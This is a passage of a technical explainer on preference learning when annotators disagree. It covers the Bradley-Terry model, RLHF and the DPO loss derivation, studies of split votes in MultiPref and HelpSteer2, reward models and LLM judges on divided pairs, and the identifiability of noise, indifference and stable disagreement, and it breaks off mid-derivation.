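# Preference learning when annotators disagree: training objectives beyond binary pairs

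## How preference pairs train a language model

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model toward responses like the preferred one. Developers do this after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, because predicting text well does not guarantee good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it half the time.

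Annotators often disagree about which of two outputs is better. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries of forum posts from two well-trained systems, people who judged the same pair agreed 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 87% when one system was visibly worse. Annotators may disagree because they are careless, because their tastes differ, or because the two summaries are about equally good. The standard training losses treat all of these cases alike.

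### Collecting the pairs

The best-known procedure comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors using a screening test and had them rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. They then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result mostly reflects the contractors' preferences and their own, not "human values" in any broader sense.

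Other interfaces record more than which response is better. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no neutral midpoint, so they had to favor one response but could show how strongly they preferred it. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena lets visitors declare a tie. Some products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Almost everyone who trains on comparisons first reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response, so the loss reflects little of this variety.

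A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). A human can pick the winner, but for much of today's data a strong language model does. For a mathematics problem or an instruction like "use only lowercase", a short program can pick it.

### From comparisons to scores

A list of winners is awkward to optimise, so developers assume that each response has a hidden numerical score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the scores generate the choices. The usual bridge is a model that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

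$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks A. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1.10 to 75%, and a gap of 2.20 to 90%.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The derivation of DPO will use this property. The differences also add up, which restricts the preferences the model can represent. If annotators prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, the model requires them to prefer A to C by exactly nine to one. Real votes may not fit this pattern. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that when preferences violate this additivity, no score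 function can represent them exactly, however large the network.

Using a single reward function $r$ also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Under this assumption, a three-to-one vote for A comes from four interchangeable people with the same tastes and some randomness in their answers. The same vote could equally come from three people who like A and one who never will.

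### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

The older way to use the pairs has two stages, and together they make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. In the first stage developers copy this model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy to give winners higher scores than losers. This is the reward model, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices under Bradley-Terry:

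$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the second stage the language model itself writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The language model in this role is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It does not chase reward without restraint. The objective is

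$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model from which training started, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. Developers pay it because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

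Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the method took a lot of compute and could be unstable, because developers had to train several models and generate new text throughout the second stage.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO optimizes the same objective without the reward model or the reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Lecture 6* goes through the short derivation almost line by line.

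First, find the policy that maximises the objective for a given reward. Write the KL term out as an average and collect everything inside one logarithm. The objective for a prompt $x$ becomes

$$-\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Call their sum $Z(x)$, divide by it, and name the result $\pi^*$:

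$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But the equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

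$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implied reward, the score that a policy assigns to a response by having made it more or less probable than the reference model did. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses, so when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a prediction of human choices in terms of the policy alone. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, and the DPO loss follows:

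$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implied rewards of the winner and the loser. The formula is the reward model's loss with the implied reward in place of the score. Each training step needs four log-probabilities, one for each of two responses under each of two models, and no newly generated text.

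The gradient raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight is close to 1 when the policy ranks the loser far above the winner and close to 0 when it ranks the winner far above the loser. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$, so the winner's probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster.

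In the 2023 experiments, DPO performed at least as well as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

### Three votes against one

Suppose four annotators compare A and B, and three prefer A. The vote share of A, the fraction of annotators who prefer it, is 3/4. Suppose also that the developer keeps all four labels, so that A is the winner in three rows of the data and B in one. With $u$ for the reward gap between A and B, the average loss on the pair is

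$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log\sigma(-u),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(u) - \tfrac34$. The minimum lies where $\sigma(u) = \tfrac34$, at $u = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. There the three rows for A push the gap up with a weight of 1/4 each, the single row for B pushes it down with a weight of 3/4, and the forces balance. The same holds for any split: Wills and colleagues state the general rule that the logistic loss is lowest at the log-odds of the vote.

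So far the gap has fully preserved the split among the annotators. In DPO, however, the gap equals $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of A over B relative to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1.10 therefore requires the log-odds to rise by 10.99, which multiplies the odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The table gives this factor for the four values of $\beta$ that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one experiment. The last column assumes that the reference model assigns A and B equal probability.

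| β | Factor on the odds of A over B | How often the policy picks B when it produces one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 45% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 1 time in 59,050 |
| 0.05 | about 3.5 billion | 1 time in 3.5 billion |

With this neutral starting point and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A and B in the same proportions as the annotators' votes. At $\beta = 0.1$ it nearly always gives A, even though one annotator in four chose B. That suits everyone if the vote for B was a mistake, but not if the annotator who cast it really is better served by B.

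The factor applies to the reference model's odds, which can be extreme for long texts. If the reference model makes B a million times more probable than A, B is still about 17 times more probable after training. The factor also describes the exact minimum for one pair trained alone. A real run fits all pairs with one set of parameters, perhaps in a single pass over the data, so it will usually stop somewhere else.

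Now suppose the developer keeps only the majority label. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because an infinite gap means infinite odds at any $\beta$. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) summarises the argument, which goes back to Azar and colleagues (2023), that with deterministic labels the Bradley-Terry reward is undefined, the KL restraint loses its effect and the policy overfits. Azar and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, for the change in log-odds. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds then rise by a factor of about 148 and stop. Under the ordinary DPO loss, a pair judged by only one annotator has the same problem as the majority label, and only similar pairs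 with the opposite verdict, or ending the training early, can limit the gap.

### Pairwise losses today

DPO is no longer the centre of attention, but it remains in regular use. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a move from the InstructGPT pipeline, through open recipes of 2024 that put DPO between imitation and reinforcement learning, to leading models of 2026 that combine many specialist models into one. *WildTrace* (2026) still lists DPO among the three typical components of post-training. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses a brief DPO stage at the end, after five rounds of reinforcement learning, with about 1,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. For open-ended quality, the open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the reward model scores the policy's current outputs.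 This approach still relies on the pairwise loss, since reward models usually learn from pairs too.

The pairs have changed more than the loss. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), developers combined pairs that a GPT model had judged with pairs that set a stronger model's response against a weaker one's. They also lowered the quality of some rejected responses to widen the contrast. Such data contains no split votes among annotators to preserve. Disagreement is a problem for pairs on which several competent judges would split.

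### What a row of data omits

The row has kept its shape throughout. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a common training library in which $\beta$ defaults to 0.1, gives as its example the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". There are no other fields. When annotators have judged the pair, the row omits:

- The vote share. After a majority vote, a pair that split three to one produces the same row as a unanimous one.
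- The annotator's identity. Without it, nobody can check whether the vote for B came from a person who votes that way every time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that forced choices without names determine only the aggregate preference and not the source of the disagreement.
- Ties. An annotator who found the responses equally good, or impossible to compare, either picked one anyway or left no trace.
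- The criterion. One annotator may have marked the more accurate response and another the shorter one.
- The reason. A verdict for A because B contains a factual error looks exactly like a verdict for A because B sounds curt.

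## Why annotators disagree, and how reward models treat divided votes

Suppose three annotators prefer response A and a fourth prefers response B. What the developer should do depends on why the fourth disagrees. If that annotator overlooked a mistake in B, the developer should discard the vote. If the prompt has two possible meanings and each response answers one of them, the model might do better to ask the user which was meant. If the fourth annotator likes short answers, B is the better response for that person. If the annotators disagree about whether a model should help with the request, someone has to choose a policy, even if the developer collects more labels.

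Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined real split votes in *Diverging Preferences* to find out what caused them. Some of their examples fit one of these four cases well. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knows some number theory will reject that answer, and one who doesn't may like its confident explanation. Better annotators would remove this disagreement, but they would still disagree about the responses to "pretend you are a postgresql server", because both followed the literal instruction. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed the database's command prompt and waited for input.

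Other examples fit less well. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discussed style and other factors in 356 words, using a numbered list, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate disagreement over length, which is a matter of taste. But the user never said who the gift was for, so the vague prompt could also explain the disagreement, and an annotator who wanted a recommendation could fault the short answer for not giving one.

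Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other listed some. People who disagree about hitting animals will disagree about which response is better, however carefully they read. But a dog trainer might reject the list because the methods don't work, in which case the vote partly reflects a disagreement about facts. The four cases help explain votes, but more than one can apply to a single vote.

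### Two datasets that keep every vote

To study disagreement, researchers need data that keeps each person's answer when several people judge the same pair. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously published with only merged labels. Most of the prompts in both datasets come from real users.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each with four annotations. Annotators pick a response or declare a tie, and say whether the preferred response is significantly or only slightly better. MultiPref's creators recruited the annotators through the survey platform Prolific, and Zhang and colleagues count 189 of them. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset also includes the annotators' expertise, their justifications, and their separate preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

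Zhang and colleagues use about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including the high-disagreement pairs that its creators left out of the version most people download, which has only about 10,000. Each pair has three to five annotators, drawn from roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. The annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness rather than comparing two responses directly. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

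"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" calls a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. This covers 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. A stricter definition requires that at least one annotator significantly preferred A and at least one significantly preferred B. That leaves 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, so HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of diverging pairs but a larger share of sharply divided ones. The annotation format probably contributes to this difference. Annotators who score responses separately can easily give both a 4, which counts as a tie, whereas a direct comparison would have nudged them to pick one.

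These remain standard datasets for work on disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses both, along with the newer HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 diverging pairs at random from each dataset and used them to list ten causes of disagreement. Three of the authors then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. The table shows the share of diverging pairs with each cause.

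| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
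| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. For example, a long answer full of headings differs from a short plain paragraph in both verbosity and format. The refusal labels also overlap, since two describe the reason for refusing and two describe which responses refuse.

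Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that factors like verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts play a part in over 75% of them. The table shows that most split votes have a sensible explanation available, but it gives weaker support to the claim that preferences, rather than annotators' errors, caused them. None of its ten causes is annotator carelessness, and its "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator noticed or minded more than another. Someone who already knows that the annotators disagreed can also nearly always find a difference in length or layout to explain it, whether or not that difference affected anyone's vote.

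The three authors who labelled the causes agreed only moderately, even though they had worked on the list together. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when all the labels on a pair had to match. Krippendorff's α, computed here to give credit for partial matches, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The percentages for individual causes are therefore approximate, but verbosity leads by enough that it is probably the most common cause.

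A small study in *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives better evidence that taste matters, because it asked seven human raters what they saw in the responses as well as which they preferred. On the disputed pairs, two raters agreed about the winner only 57.6% of the time, barely above chance, but they agreed on 92.8% of their judgements about the responses' attributes. So they mostly noticed the same things and weighed them differently, whereas carelessness would have lowered both figures.

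Annotators also make mistakes. *NUTMEG* (2025) merges labels in a way that accounts for both incompetent annotators and systematic disagreement, and models trained on the result significantly outperform those trained on conventionally merged labels. This suggests that some disagreement is legitimate and some is error.

Some votes also split because the two responses are about equally good. The list of ten causes barely covers this, since Zhang and colleagues removed pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does account for it, sorting pairs by whether the prompt has one correct answer or several and whether the two responses are paraphrases of each other. People who can declare a tie do so more often when the options are closely matched. In Chatbot Arena votes, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie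 rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models are almost equally popular.

### Who disagrees about harm

Disagreement over safety appears in MultiPref but is almost absent from HelpSteer2. Both datasets have only three to five annotators per pair, too few to show much about who disagrees with whom. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, from 0 for a question about the weather in Seattle to 100 for a request for help with trafficking children. The raters also answered questionnaires about their background, values, empathy and moral outlook.

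The prompts in PluriHarms are deliberately borderline. The researchers took 5,692 existing prompts, had a language model rewrite each at eleven levels of harm, and selected 150 so that 64% came from the middle three levels. The ratings can therefore show where disagreement arises, but not how common it is in ordinary use. They varied most for prompts that the researchers had placed in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, which either a researcher or a person at risk might ask.

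The prompt's topic explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harms. The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while male, liberal or more educated raters gave lower ones. Some traits mattered mainly for certain topics. For example, the effect of child harm on ratings varied with political affiliation, though the difference was very small.

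Li and colleagues read these results as proof that the disagreement is systematic, and note that most of the variation in their data lies between prompts, which limits what traits could explain. Both points are fair, but 6.9% is still discouraging for anyone hoping to predict a person's judgement from age, education and politics. Fitting safety models to individual raters improved their predictions significantly, which suggests that people differ in stable ways that demographic data don't capture. Some of the gain, however, may simply come from some raters habitually giving higher scores than others.

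### Reward models on divided pairs

An ordinary reward model can represent a divided vote by giving the two responses nearly equal scores. The question is whether reward models do this in practice.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained one version on the majority label and another on all the labels. For the Bradley-Terry models, they also measured decisiveness, which is the average probability that the model gives to whichever response it favours. A value of 0.5 would mean no preference.

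On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.786 on pairs whose annotators agreed and 0.798 on diverging pairs. The difference is too small to be meaningful, so the model was just as confident when annotators were divided. Its score fell to 0.66 on ties. It had therefore learned something about when two responses are equally good, but nothing detectable about when people will disagree over which is better.

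Training on all the votes preserves the split on a single pair trained alone, but on new pairs it lowered the model's confidence both where annotators agreed (to 0.67) and on ties (to 0.58). Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small reward gaps could identify the sharply divided pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly drawn pair of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. The majority-label model scored 0.458 and the all-labels model 0.438. Two much larger public reward models also scored below 0.5, with 0.494 for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and 0.400 for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron.

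The problem is slightly milder on HelpSteer2. A model trained to predict the merged 1-to-5 scores directly put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and this gap shrank to 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when they had called a tie. On sharply divided pairs, however, the gap was 1.34. Every single-score model on HelpSteer2 was slightly worse than chance at detecting sharp division, scoring between 0.48 and 0.49.

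Keeping the votes helps little because the model still has to predict from the text alone that people will split on a new pair. One likely obstacle is that the features that divide people also sway the average vote. If most annotators like long, well-organised answers and a sizeable minority strongly dislike them, a reward model learns to add points for length and headings, and it then produces large gaps on exactly the pairs that divide people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related finding from early experiments, in which reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on spurious cues such as text format.

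Padmakumar and colleagues found a related weakness in a smaller, older reward model that was very popular at the time. For each of 150 pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several. Part of this gap arose because prompts with several correct answers came more often from datasets the model had not trained on, but the gap was still clear on datasets it had trained on, at 0.835 and 0.691. Whether the two responses were paraphrases made almost no difference to the correlation. The estimates are guesses about other people's votes, so this is weaker evidence than MultiPref's four real votes per pair, but the results agree.

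### Language models as judges

Developers who use a language model to label training pairs often use one to judge the finished model too, usually by asking which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues ran such a judge on their pairs with the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt, which allows ties. The table shows how often the judge chose one response over the other.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
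|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Sharply divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge's results resemble those of the reward models. The judge called more ties when people found the responses equally good, but when people were sharply divided, it named a winner at least as often as when they agreed. It was somewhat less likely to name a winner only on the broader set of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2.

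The judge also favored certain kinds of responses on divided pairs. When one response complied with a questionable request and the other refused, it picked the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, it preferred responses that recommended professional help or proposed a solution, and those that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time. On ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while those that asked the user to clarify scored 6.94.

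These leanings can distort a benchmark. WildBench has a language model score responses to prompts from real users. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts the spread of annotators' scores to find the 50 prompts on which five leading models' responses were most divisive, then read them. In 21, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge scored the compliant response higher every time. Eight others were underspecified. In six of those, some model had asked for clarification, and it lost in five. If a developer decides that a model should refuse whenever a reasonable person would want it to, or ask when a request is unclear, the model will lose points for doing so. The counts are small and come from prompts picked for being divisive, so they don't show how much a typical WildBench score would change.

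The judge in these tests dates from 2024. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five other models of that generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 900 questions without a consensus answer. Where data on human answers existed, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had been chosen by more than 70% of people. When asked for their own view, the models often chose "debatable" from the options given. When they judged between two short texts that argued opposite sides, they called far fewer ties, and this held for every model and dataset. The more decisive a judge was, the further its verdicts were from the distribution of human answers. Some of this may be because the judges considered how well each text argued, and one text can argue better than another even if the question has no answer. But a developer who trains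 on these verdicts still gets a preference for one side.

A pairwise judge's tendency to pick a winner can recover real information that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score responses one at a time and then compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. On pairs where one response was known to be better but the separate scores were equal, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. When annotators disagree, however, the same tendency turns a divided vote into a confident verdict.

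Sampling an LLM judge's verdict many times and measuring the spread may not reveal how much people disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares that spread with the spread of human ratings on HelpSteer2. The two correlate weakly for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and not at all for complexity and verbosity, even though verbosity is the most common cause of diverging preferences in that dataset. Longer reasoning doesn't obviously help either. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* reports that models trained to reason with automatically checkable rewards get better at most annotation tasks but worse at predicting disagreement. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, likewise found that prompted models didn't recover the structure of human disagreement, even with step-by-step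 reasoning.

Recent models still judge differently from human voters. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents by people's votes, tested three current models as judges on 500 of its comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro matched the human vote in 66% to 67% of cases. Two people often agree no more than that, so the figure alone is weak evidence of a gap. But all three judges also gave more weight to statistical justification than the voters did, and less to visual clarity. When any of the three replaced the voters, the resulting ranking of agents correlated only weakly to moderately with the human one. None of these later studies repeats the comparison on MultiPref with a 2026 judge, so the exact figure of 73.8% may well have changed.

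### What a win rate can't settle

Researchers usually test a new training objective by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response to a baseline's. Win rate is nearly useless for evaluating an objective meant to account for disagreement among annotators.

Suppose three in four people prefer answer A to a prompt and the fourth prefers B. One policy always answers A, and another matches the votes by answering A three quarters of the time and B otherwise. When both answer A, they tie and get half a point each. In the remaining quarter of cases, the first answers A and the second answers B, and a judge that always sides with the majority gives the point to the first. The first policy therefore wins 62.5% to 37.5%. With randomly chosen human voters as judges, it would still win, by about 56% to 44%. Any average over all voters favors the majority's answer,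 and a judge that always sides with the majority increases that advantage. The win rate can't show whether always answering A is right, because comparing policies by win rate already assumes that the majority's answer is better.

*RE-PO* (2025) proposes an objective that estimates how reliable each annotator is. It trains models on MultiPref, chosen because its annotators genuinely disagree, and evaluates them with AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the better answer. The gains held up when a second language model did the judging, which is good evidence that the trained models write answers such judges like. It remains open whether the models serve annotators in the minority any better, and adding more language-model judges wouldn't settle that question.

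Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks keep only the prompts on which people agree. This is sensible for measuring overall ability, but it removes every prompt that could show the benefit of an objective designed for divided votes. Such an objective needs to be tested against the votes of people whose labels were not used in training.

Even that test can mislead, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using human ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability. On the most contested items, language-model judges sometimes seemed to agree with the pooled human rating better than people agreed with each other. This is partly because a median of several ratings is more stable than one person's rating, and partly because of how items are selected. If researchers pick items because certain raters disagreed, those raters will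 look inconsistent on them. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place on contested code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage. In a fair comparison over all items, the best judges from the original studies did worse than held-out humans on all three tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

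## What preference labels can reveal about the source of disagreement

Suppose again that three in four annotators prefer response A, and a developer wants to know why the rest disagree. Asking thousands more people would let the developer estimate the share who choose A more precisely, but it wouldn't explain the disagreement. If the share stayed at three in four, it could be because people in general lean toward A but sometimes choose B, or because a quarter of people always prefer B.

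Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. The total of a restaurant bill, for example, doesn't identify the price of each dish. When the available data don't identify a quantity, a larger reward model or a longer training run can't fix the problem. The developer needs either a different kind of data or an extra assumption.

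### Three quantities behind one vote

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota model the votes on a single pair of responses, A and B. Each annotator has a stable type, which covers everything about them that stays the same between judgements. The annotator's real reaction is that A is better, that B is better, or something non-binary, such as "equally good" or "I can't compare these". For a given type, let $m$ be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let $a$ be the probability of a non-binary reaction. Then $m$ is 1 for someone who always prefers A and $-1$ for someone who always prefers B. It is 0 both for someone who wavers evenly between the two and for someone who never has a preference.

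Three quantities then describe the whole population:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Here $\mu$ is the aggregate preference, $\tau$ is the persistent disagreement between people, and $\alpha$ is the non-binary mass, the share of reactions that favor neither response.

Many interfaces accept only A or B. The model assumes that people with no preference then flip a fair coin, so an anonymous label favors A with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in that formula. A three-to-one vote for A gives $\mu = 0.5$, and an even vote gives $\mu = 0$. The labels contain no further information about the pair.

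The value of $\mu$ does put limits on the other two. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the possible combinations are exactly those with

$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau + \alpha + \mu^2 \le 1,$$

where neither $\alpha$ nor $\tau$ can be negative.

The limits hold because each person's probabilities sum to one. Someone who reacts in a non-binary way with probability $a$ has only $1-a$ left to divide between A and B, so $|m| \le 1-a$. Averaging over people gives the limit on $\alpha$. Since $|m|$ is never more than 1, we also have $m^2 \le |m| \le 1-a$. The average of $m^2$ is $\tau + \mu^2$, so $\tau + \mu^2 \le 1-\alpha$, which gives the limit on $\tau$.

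The proof uses two populations with the same $\mu$ and $\alpha$ to show that every combination within the limits can occur. In one, everyone is identical, so $\tau = 0$. In the other, each person always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, and $\tau$ reaches its maximum. Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every value of $\tau$ in between.

For the three-to-one vote, the extreme cases are:

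| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A three times in four and B otherwise | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters always prefer A, one quarter always prefers B | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half always prefer A, half never have a preference | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Everyone prefers A half the time and has no preference otherwise | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last two populations, nobody ever prefers B. Every vote for B comes from someone who picked at random because they could not answer "neither".

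No statistical test on anonymous forced choices can tell these populations apart. For any test, the chance of error when everyone wavers and the chance of error when there are two camps add up to exactly 1, so one of them is at least 50%, however many labels are collected. Forced choices on other pairs don't help, because this model allows a person's opinions about different pairs to be unrelated.

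### Asking twice, and accepting "no preference"

An evenly split vote has three extreme explanations. The table shows the results each would produce if the developer asked the same person twice or let people abstain.

| Explanation of a 50/50 vote | τ | α | One person gives two different answers | People abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise: everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
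| Two stable camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Universal indifference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

To tell whether disagreement comes from noise, indifference or a split between two camps of annotators, a developer needs to repeat questions and also let annotators abstain. Repeated questions identify the two camps but can't separate noise from indifference. Abstentions identify indifference, but without repeated questions the developer can't tell noise from a split between camps.

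Repeats also measure the size of $\tau$. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the probability that two random people give different forced answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that one person does so when asked twice. Then

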